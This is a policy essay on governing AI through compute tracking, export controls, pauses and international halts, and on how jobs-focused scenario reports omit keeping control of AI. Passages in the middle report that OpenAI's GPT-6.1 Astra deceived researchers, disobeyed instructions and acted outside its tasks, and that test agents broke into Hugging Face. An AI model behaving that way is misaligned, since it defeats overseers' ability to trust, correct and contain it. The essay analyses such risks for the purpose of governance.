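Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers produced by training), others can use the model without repeating the training. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which a fast home connection can download in a few hours, and a handful of chips can run them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, which is further training that can remove safeguards or add skills, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. For the example model, this is under 3.6 × 10²³ operations, far below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for systemic risk and the 10²⁶ used in California and New York. Barnett adds that nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted.

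Smuggled chips escape the rules. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believes people are smuggling computers with his company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips have no traceable owner. If a hundredth of these ended up in one place, they could train the example model in about three and a half months, provided they are as fast as H100s.

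China also makes its own AI chips, through companies such as Huawei, and a tracking system built into American chips cannot cover them. Tracking them would require China's agreement or closely monitoring the machines and memory that its factories import.

### The law in late 2026

The EU has the widest powers. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). As amended this year, the AI Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated in October).

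US federal rules concern where chips go. The November rule took effect on the 19th, and data centres that already serve the companies it covers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. At the same time, the government formally repealed most of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, including an export category for model weights that it had already declined to enforce.

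*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three further bills that Congress is about to add to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad. None of the three had become law by early December.

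The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), Nvidia has since said it will require overseas "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use the Fleet Intelligence tool, though it has not said when.

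The Chip Security Act may be weaker than it sounds. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the version a House committee passed in March would let the government accept periodic inspections instead of electronic tracking. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. The government would also have up to a year to impose the requirement.

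California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers based on how much compute they use to train a model. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot avoid the law by dividing training into stages. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller companies are exempt from them, even if they have a dangerous model.

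Beijing has denounced the three federal bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It was objecting to American restrictions, so it remains unclear whether China would accept a cap that bound both countries. The restrictions could make such a cap harder to verify, because they give China more reason to build a chip industry that outsiders cannot inspect.

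### What remains if operators control their AI

A planner who assumes that operators can control their AI can support all the federal measures. At the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, and its leading Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, disagreed on much but both spoke of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also justifies the November rule on grounds of national security, along with the worldwide adoption of American technology. If anything, rivalry is a stronger reason to keep chips from China when AI reliably obeys whoever owns it.

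Misuse gives the planner a reason to keep some thresholds as well. A model that helps an amateur build a biological weapon is dangerous precisely because it does what its user wants. The assumption removes only part of each instrument:

| Instrument | Purpose that remains | Purpose that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and duties above a threshold | Finding models that could help criminals or terrorists | Finding models that might hide their goals or resist shutdown |
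| Customer checks | Keeping out hostile states and criminals | Noticing an AI system that rents chips for itself |
| Chip tracking | Catching smugglers | Finding chips that could train an uncontrollable model |
| Licences | Controlling exports and dangerous knowledge | Stopping a training run until its developer can show that it will stay in control |
| Verified caps | Limiting an arms race | Preventing AI that nobody can control |

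Chip tracking is the compute policy least likely to disappear when foresight assumes controllable AI, because catching smugglers may well justify its cost even if control never fails. Barnett argues that governments need largely the same equipment to slow, steer or stop AI development, so a government that tracks chips because of China would already have some of what a cap on compute requires.

Chip tracking designed to stop smuggling would lack the most important part of what a government would need to respond to a loss of control. The Chip Security Act covers chips that leave the United States, but most AI chips are in American data centres, where several of the leading companies train their models. A government worried about smuggling has no reason to track those chips or to develop technology for telling what a chip is computing, which Barnett reports has not advanced beyond prototypes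 and demonstrations. If control began to fail at an American company, the tracking system would not detect it, because the chips would still be where they belonged.

If AI is assumed to be controllable, governments have no dangerous training to detect and treat compute only as something to get more of. Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, launched in December 2024, for example, offers up to C$700 million to help companies build data centres, up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers and up to C$300 million to help researchers and smaller firms pay for computing time. All three programmes increase supply, and none requires users to disclose what they will train. The budget that funded the strategy also paid for Canada's AI safety institute, so the government does not necessarily take control for granted. But the two policies are separate, even though a government that pays for supercomputers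 could easily require their users to report large training runs.

Barnett argues that governments should act now because they may want to restrain AI later, and by then chips could have spread too widely or training become too cheap for them to do so. Nobody can predict when that point will come. As with a warning system, preserving the ability to restrain AI is worthwhile only if control might fail.

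### Power, privacy and cost

Critics worry that compute rules would leave fewer people in control of AI. Barnett advises selling fewer chips to small buyers and having them rent from large cloud companies instead, because chips in a few big data centres are easier to track. Those companies would then decide who gets compute. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare also include kill switches, which could let a government shut down a rival's hospitals or a critic's business. Rules that prevent a failure of operator control could therefore weaken collective control.

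Supporters can reply that current thresholds affect very few people. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s costs about $140 million, and anyone who can spend that much can also cover the cost of the paperwork. This argument weakens as thresholds fall. A run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $1.4 million, and the strictest of the eight proposals would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s, which a university department might own. Falling thresholds would therefore extend the rules to many more people just as the rules became harder to enforce.

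The objection about surveillance applies to some instruments much more than others. Tracking a chip's location reveals little about the people who use it. Monitoring what the chip computes could expose trade secrets and private data, though researchers are developing cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove what it trained without showing the data. Barnett also considers restricting research on more efficient training, and enforcing this by tracking scientists and interviewing them regularly. Cryptography would not make such enforcement less intrusive, but he expects a cap to hold for only a few months without some restriction of this kind.

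Compute governance measures differ widely in cost. Nvidia offers its tracking software for free, whereas refusing sales is expensive. ASML, for example, expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Governments already accept that expense because of their rivalry with China. Tracking domestic chips as well would lose fewer sales, because nobody would have to refuse a customer, but rivalry gives governments no reason to do it. The case for it depends on the possibility that people will fail to control AI.

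## Limits on AI development

A government that can find the chips still has to decide whether to limit AI development. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday in September 2026. Slowing down can mean anything from one company withholding one model to a decades-long worldwide ban.

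### From a company's decision to a treaty

The mildest limit is a company's own rule against releasing or training a model it considers too dangerous. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short on safety. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

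A company can apply such a rule immediately, without waiting for a law. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and its decision did not bind its rivals. A rule about release also does not prevent harm during testing, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only about a month longer.

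Governments can also set legal conditions for training or release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies assess the risks each time they start training a leading model or using one internally. Official or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if it found the risk unacceptable. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing, but the governor vetoed it.

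Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. He hopes this will prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement or understanding. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the delay these periods would cause. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause. He expects that even if the longer period applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day period would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The delays are probably so short partly because companies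 could keep using the previous model while they waited. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop.

A third kind of limit bans particular abilities or uses. In the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. The suggested bans include AI controlling nuclear weapons, conducting mass surveillance and copying itself without permission. To enforce a ban on an ability, a regulator would have to define it, test for it and block any model that had it. But abilities are hard to separate. A model that understands viruses well enough to help design a vaccine may also be able to help design a weapon.

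A pause stops development for a fixed time or until some condition is met. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. A statement from October 2025 called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported doing so. The statement didn't specify who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus.

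The most drastic limit is an international halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out terms for one. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10²⁴ operations and required approval for those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, and inspectors would monitor AI chips.

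The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, because models could otherwise keep improving without more compute. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition could take stronger measures to disrupt any project that continued. The halt might last for decades. Conditions for ending it could include several years in which alignment researchers reliably solved the problems they worked on. Scher and colleagues concede that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement, and suggest building up to it in stages.

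On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, as Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence among the practices that the nonprofits allege are unlawful.

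The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law and accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers. Private plaintiffs can use that law only if they have lost money or property, and the nonprofits say the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from other work. No court had ruled on the claims by mid-November. Even a complete victory would bind only the defendants, so Chinese developers could continue.

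### What a year's delay has to achieve

Suppose delaying AI development by a year would cause a loss B, and a failure to control AI would cause a loss V from which people could never recover. The delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that failure by more than B/V.

If the delay costs £30 billion, about 1% of the UK's GDP, it has to lower the chance of a £10,000 billion loss by more than 0.3 percentage points to be worthwhile.

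| Chance of loss without delay | Chance with delay | Expected saving | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | £100bn | £70bn gain |
| 5% | 4.9% | £10bn | £20bn loss |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | £30bn loss |
| 0% (control assumed) | 0% | 0 | £30bn loss |

A temporary pause is useful only if there is a danger and some way to use the time. The last row of the table covers a planner who assumes AI can be controlled, for whom a delay has only downsides. The row above gives the same result for someone who expects disaster but thinks researchers would learn nothing from an extra year. That person might still support a permanent halt, which would prevent the disaster for as long as it held.

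In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He thinks current models reveal enough that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects the safety work to take many years, and Scher and colleagues want to allow for decades. They all take failures of control seriously but disagree about how much an extra year would improve safety.

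### Formal models of timing

Economists have tried to work out how much risk is worth accepting for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), published before his work on safety spending, Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. Society can run it for as long as it likes and then switch it off for good. It should stop when

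v = g/δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts with v at about 6, which is below the g/δ of 10, so society should start running the AI. As people grow richer, extra income matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises until it reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value:

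| γ | Years before stopping | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.4% |

Economists often use values of γ between 1 and 3, so the model can support either decades of growth or an early stop. If AI also saved lives, for instance by curing diseases, society should accept much more risk. Assuming that AI can be controlled sets δ to zero, which makes g/δ infinite and implies that society should never stop.

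*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly industries should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might cause a disaster. Some industries might be unable to return to the old technology after a disaster. Each year without one is evidence that the technology is safe, so society should adopt it slowly at first and speed up later. If the damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because a disaster would do more damage. Companies that don't pay for all the damage adopt the technology too soon.

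The danger in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is misuse of AI, so their case for going slowly doesn't depend on AI escaping control. But the model concerns adoption rather than training, so it supports temporarily keeping AI out of risky industries more directly than it supports a cap on development.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches conclusions that often favour speed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by ending ageing. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when

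(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, so the 97% figure depends mostly on the assumed cure for ageing.

Waiting to launch superintelligence can still be worthwhile. In the model, about one person in 40 dies each year before the launch, so each further year of waiting must reduce the risk enough to make up for those deaths. When the risk is 50%, a year's wait must lower it by about 1.2 percentage points. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, society should wait about nine years, until the risk falls to about 19%. If the risk starts at 5%, society should launch at once. If AI is assumed to be controllable, any delay leads to more deaths, up to 62 million a year if superintelligence could prevent every death.

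In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once the system exists, because researchers can test it directly. The best plan is often to build the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. But the pause works only if the developer can contain the system during it, and agents have attacked Hugging Face while still in testing.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive today. If future generations also matter, extinction is a much greater loss and avoiding it can justify far longer delays, as he argued in 2003. He posted the paper on a forum with a warning that it leaves out factors needed for an overall judgment. Its comparison of launching superintelligence to having surgery also has a weakness, because a patient decides for one person while a developer would decide for everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that old and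 sick people gain more from an early launch than young and healthy people do.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that people can keep control of AI without drastic limits. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which changed society over decades because organisations adapt slowly. However capable an AI system is, it has power only if people give it access to money, machines or information. Companies have good reason to do so only after the system has proved reliable in less important work.

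Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that control doesn't require a perfectly aligned model. Engineers already make unreliable components safe with restricted permissions, monitoring, audits and automatic cut-offs. Rather than restrict AI, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to build resilience by strengthening defences that work whichever model an attacker uses and by learning from incidents. They argue that if governments restricted powerful AI to a few companies, one failure could affect everyone, and less competition would leave society with fewer ways to adapt. They also think estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to justify drastic policies.

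Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons that later events can test, whereas a scenario set that never mentions control gives readers no reasoning to examine. The incidents of summer 2026 support some of those reasons. According to OpenAI, its existing monitoring software would have given early warning of the Hugging Face attack, so ordinary precautions might have been enough without a pause in development.

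But OpenAI had not used that software on the tests, and competition gives companies a reason to keep skipping such precautions. Slow adoption offered no protection either, because the agents did the damage before anyone had adopted them. AI companies themselves have been quick to adopt AI. Amodei says progress has sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI now does more of the work of building its successors.

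Building resilience also takes time. Scher and colleagues argue that attackers may gain the advantage before defenders have secured everything, and that some attacks, such as those using engineered viruses, may remain cheaper to launch than to stop. This is a reason to delay dangerous models while defences improve, even if every model obeys its user.

### Would rivals stop?

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues accept part of this argument. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A deal between the United States and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. A pause that only changes who builds the system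 may not reduce the risk, and could increase it if the new leader is less careful.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the profit motive and President Trump's opposition as further obstacles. It also reports that Amodei thinks the easiest deal to reach with China would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Whichever side is ahead would lose less of its lead under such a limit than under a full stop, but each side would still have to check the other's laboratories.

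Whether a rival would keep to an agreement depends partly on how dangerous it thinks AI is. Suppose two countries have agreed to stop, and one considers cheating. It would gain 10 if its AI worked as intended and lose 100 if the AI caused a catastrophe. If x is the chance of a catastrophe, cheating pays when

10 × (1 − x) > 100x

This holds when x is below about 9%. At 20%, even a selfish government would keep its word. At zero, each government would want to cheat and would expect the other to do the same. A planner who assumes AI is controllable therefore sees no need for a treaty and has an extra reason to think one would fail.

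The estimate of x that matters is the rival's own, and governments may overestimate their ability to avoid accidents. Partly for this reason, Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research before it negotiates, to show China that it takes the danger seriously. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

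Pauses can also backfire. Bostrom warns that an early pause could seem pointless and make people less willing to stop later, and that an exemption for national security could move the work into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended. A strong enforcement system could also help a government become totalitarian. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, which would be a greater threat to freedom. Their reply holds only if somebody can control a superintelligence, and it gives people who assume operator control a reason to want limits.

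### Do takeover scenarios distract from present harms?

Some critics think takeover scenarios draw attention and money away from harms AI already causes, such as unfair policing and the growing power of large technology companies. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered infrastructure, politics or the companies that build AI. They want researchers to spend less effort on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how society uses AI today.

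This criticism applies to some arguments for a halt, which move quickly from an AI system with a strange goal to human extinction. But Bareis and colleagues collected their papers in September 2024, almost two years before agents broke into real companies. They also reviewed only papers from two academic databases. Much technical safety research appears first, or only, in preprints and company reports, so the review provides little evidence about the quality of that research.

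In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether worry about one AI risk crowds out worry about another, using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them but no less worried about present harms. Legislators have limited time, however, so a parliament that spent a year on a treaty limiting AI development might still neglect facial recognition.

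### Limits that survive the assumption

Some limits on AI make sense because it does what its owner wants. Reliable AI would make it easier for a police state to track its critics. The EU already bans social scoring and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and neither ban depends on AI escaping human control. An autonomous weapon that never disobeys can still make it easier to start a war or massacre civilians, and a companion chatbot can harm a child by keeping them talking for hours, as its designers intended.

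Most such rules limit how people use AI but leave developers free to build more capable systems. Misuse can justify stricter rules when a use is very dangerous and hard to police. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can reliably stop a terrorist from using it, so a government might forbid the release of a model that could help make a biological weapon.

If AI were assumed to be controllable, the November lawsuit would lose only some of its arguments. The full title of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks, and people can use obedient AI for both. The plaintiffs' warning about a permanent loss of control would disappear, as would the proposed red line against AI that copies itself without permission, but the one against mass surveillance would remain. OpenAI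 might still have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, since customers don't want a model that ignores instructions, but it would have had no reason to treat the model's deception as a warning about more capable models.

A planner who assumes only that operators can control their AI could also support limits on development to prevent gradual disempowerment, which might be just as impossible to reverse. But people lose influence mainly through the way institutions adopt AI, so rules about which decisions AI may make would address the problem more directly than a cap on training.

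A long international halt is the hardest limit to justify if AI is assumed to be controllable. Scher and colleagues say that people who don't worry about misalignment may still support a halt because of unemployment, war or misuse. They also think humanity could probably survive those dangers, which lowers V and raises the required reduction in risk. A government worried only about unemployment would have to show that stopping AI worldwide was better than taxing its profits and supporting people who lose their jobs.

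## Adoption and reskilling, the recommendations that remain

People who worry about AI mainly because of jobs usually want organisations to adopt it well and workers to learn the skills that go with it. They rarely ask for a halt. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*, written in January 2026 to help companies plan for 2030, is a prominent example.

### Four futures for jobs

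The Forum built its scenarios on two axes: how fast AI becomes more capable and independent, and how many workers have the skills to use it.

| | Many workers have AI skills | Few workers have AI skills |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential AI progress | Supercharged Progress | The Age of Displacement |
| Incremental AI progress | Co-Pilot Economy | Stalled Progress |

The scenarios don't use control over AI as an axis, but each of the three kinds of control weakens in at least one of them. In Supercharged Progress, some workers oversee hundreds of "digital employees", and the top risks include weakening control over AI agents. This is the closest the scenarios come to a failure of operator control. In The Age of Displacement, effective oversight fails because some companies that lack skilled staff let agents make decisions with little or no supervision. Collective control is also in doubt in that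 scenario, because many governments struggle to preserve democratic oversight once autonomous systems make key decisions. Even in the calmer Co-Pilot Economy, people rely on AI so heavily that they use their own judgement less.

The Forum therefore does not assume that people will keep control of AI, but it leaves out misalignment, apart from a remark that "looming AGI risks" weigh on the economic outlook. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches people at most cognitive tasks. The Forum doesn't explain what the risks are.

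Each scenario also has the same eight indicators, such as unemployment, productivity growth and consumer confidence. A company that tracked them would see how many businesses were scaling up AI agents (23% at the start), but not how often agents misbehaved or people overruled them.

The Forum gives 15 pieces of advice that each apply to a single scenario, and a few concern control. For The Age of Displacement, it advises companies to set up roles and decision-making procedures for people "to ensure oversight and control over critical processes", and to use several AI tools so that they don't depend on one model or provider. For the Co-Pilot Economy, it advises them to define which processes are uniquely human.

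### Nine strategies for every future

The Forum lists nine "no-regret" strategies to help businesses prepare for any of the four scenarios. Four mainly concern adopting AI. The Forum advises companies to start with small experiments on low-risk problems and expand what works, invest in workflows that combine people with AI agents, invest in reliable data, and build a culture that trusts new technology.

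Three strategies concern skills. One is for companies to develop technology and talent together, so that employees learn about AI as they work. Another is to anticipate which skills will run short and help workers move between occupations. The third is to have older employees learn from younger ones, who the Forum thinks generally know AI better. The list of nine ends with advice to prepare for different effects across occupations and markets, and to work with partners such as universities and software vendors.

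None of the nine strategies has control over AI as its main purpose, and the advice on critical processes, multiple providers and uniquely human work is not among them. Some do include safeguards. Under the strategy on culture, companies would implement "ethical guardrails" and be open about how they develop and use AI, to address bias and build accountability. Under the one on experiments, they would scale up carefully and learn from failures while those failures do little damage. A company that followed this advice would be much safer than one that gave agents access to everything at once.

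Oversight seems to qualify as a no-regret strategy, but the Forum did not list it as one. The Forum names weak control, missing oversight or over-reliance among the top risks in three of its four scenarios. In Stalled Progress, AI applications are "brittle", so people should check their output there too. The case for listing investment in agentic workflows is weaker. Over-reliance on agents is a top risk in The Age of Displacement, and overcommitment to AI is one in Stalled Progress, where only a few leading companies adopt agents that run whole processes. A planner who tested each measure against each scenario would probably have kept oversight and marked agentic workflows "Modify" in at least two scenarios.

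The World Economic Forum may not have tested these strategies that way. They came out of workshops and consultations with chief strategy officers and other experts, and the Forum calls them "potential" no-regret moves. Strategists discussing what their companies should do next may talk more about investment than about how to switch something off. The Forum says the paper should help leaders stress-test their assumptions, but the list includes no strategy for testing whether they can still control their AI systems.

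### Similar advice for governments

Jobs and Skills Australia, the government's workforce planning agency, made similar recommendations in *Our Gen AI Transition* (August 2025). The report estimates that about 4% of Australian workers are in occupations where generative AI, which produces text, images and code, could already automate a large part of the work, while 79% are in occupations with little potential for automation. The agency therefore expects AI to change more jobs than it eliminates, though it warns that its estimates will change as the technology improves.

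Five of its ten recommendations concern skills: a general effort across the education system, basic digital skills, AI content in qualifications, short courses, and training for teachers. Three concern coordination, including a national agreement between government, employers and others in the labour market. The other two are that governments set a good example in their own use of AI and collect regular data on the transition.

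The OECD's *Skills in the AI Age*, published in July 2026, has an even narrower focus. MLex (2026) lists six policies that the OECD recommends to governments: strengthen education and training, expand lifelong learning, train more AI specialists, teach everyone AI literacy, encourage employers to provide training, and coordinate better. The table sorts all 25 recommendations by main purpose.

| Main purpose | World Economic Forum | Jobs and Skills Australia | OECD | Total |
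|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and training | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Adoption of AI, including data | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Coordination and partnerships | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Planning and monitoring | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Keeping control of AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Another reader might sort a few of these recommendations differently, because a strategy to develop technology and talent together is partly about adoption. The last row would change only if that reader counted a recommendation that includes a safeguard, such as the Forum's advice on culture or the Australian advice on how governments use AI.

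Other work on jobs follows the same pattern. *Preparing for 2040* (2025), from the EU's vocational training agency Cedefop, presents four scenarios for adult training in the EU. In the darkest, organisations use AI mainly for control and profit, and most jobs disappear. Cedefop left its strategic objectives to a later phase, but the foreword already calls for better-connected ways of learning "whatever the scenario". The International Labour Organization and a UN commission have written three scenarios for Arab countries in 2035. According to Digital Watch's *International Labour Organization warns AI could reshape labour markets*, the outcome depends on policies for skills, labour protection and social support.

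Actual policy has a similar emphasis. The OECD's *AI and work* reviewed labour-market measures in the G7 countries, the EU and parts of Latin America. Governments had done most on AI skills and adoption, while measures on privacy, transparency and accountability were still emerging. One likely reason is that every government already has education and employment ministries with budgets to act on advice about skills.

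### Does the assumption explain the advice?

The Forum writes for companies, which cannot set compute thresholds, sign treaties or decide how much public money goes to alignment research. That is enough to explain why none of these appears among the nine strategies. But companies can keep staff who are able to run a process by hand, test how many errors their reviewers catch, and restrict what an agent may access. The strategies leave out these measures too, and writing for companies doesn't explain why, especially as the Forum recommends something similar for one of its scenarios.

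An assumption of control doesn't explain the omission well either, because the Forum describes control weakening. It drops its advice on control only when it reduces four sets of recommendations to one list. Control is not an axis, so the method didn't require the workshops to ask which strategies would still work if control failed. This is a lesser fault than assuming control, but an executive who reads only the summary and the list will get much the same advice as if the Forum had assumed it.

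The Australian study has a better reason for leaving out guardrails for high-risk AI. A footnote explains that other government processes were dealing with them and that they were beyond the study's scope. The agency adds that such rules strongly affect how AI changes workplaces. Dividing the work this way causes problems only if the other processes fail to deal with guardrails or if readers treat a skills plan as the whole of AI policy.

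Documents written for people who can set broader policy can help show whether scenarios with open questions about control lead to different advice. One example is *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that began with 512 combinations. It places five scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress and how few organisations lead it. Control also varies across the scenarios, though it is not one of the axes, and each scenario has two endings. In Big AI, for instance, agents are very capable but not fully reliable, so companies still need people to oversee them.

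Another example comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, which held a workshop with Canada's Privy Council Office in March 2025 for about 30 people from security agencies, AI research and industry. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026), combines five rates of progress, two levels of controllability, and three possibilities for the number of developers at the frontier. This gives 30 combinations, from which the report selects five.

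| Document | Audience | Treatment of control | Main risks named | Policies proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Companies | Not an axis, but weakens in some scenarios | Job losses, over-reliance on agents, concentrated power | Adoption, data, skills, partnerships |
| Jobs and Skills Australia | Government, employers, educators | Left to other government processes | Job losses, inequality, skills mismatches | Training, coordination, careful government use, monitoring |
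| OECD, on skills | Governments | Outside its subject | Job losses, social and economic harm | Training, AI literacy, coordination |
| Centre for Future Generations | Policymakers | Open; safeguards may fail to keep up | Loss of control, concentrated power, social upheaval, misuse | Government expertise, faster rules, better foresight, safety standards, resilience |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Security officials and other policymakers | One of three variables | Misuse, war, tyranny, gradual disempowerment, rogue superintelligence | Adoption, retraining, limits on adoption, arms control, a conditional ban on AGI and superintelligence |

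The two documents that leave open whether AI can be controlled both propose measures to keep control, but they differ greatly in how far they go. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* warns that humanity could lose control over AI, yet mostly asks governments to hire technical experts, make policy faster and attach numbers to their scenarios. It sees a role for international safety standards but doubts that countries can verify what happens inside one another's data centres, and fears that they will cooperate only after a serious incident. It does not call for a halt or a cap on compute. Treating control as uncertain evidently leaves room for strict limits but does not always lead to them.

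Cass-Beggs and da Mota go further and want governments to prevent anyone from building AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. Only one of their six main groups of recommendations concerns adoption and retraining, and there they call for "reliable and controllable" AI tools. In another, they ask governments to identify areas where AI adoption may need limits, such as nuclear launch decisions, critical infrastructure and personal companionship.

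Their report also lets us compare recommendations made to the same audience. In the scenario where progress stalls and AI becomes easier to control, they advise governments to spread AI widely, retrain displaced workers and strengthen defences against misuse. The jobs documents make similar recommendations. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of control, though, because AI in this scenario is also much less capable than in most of the others.

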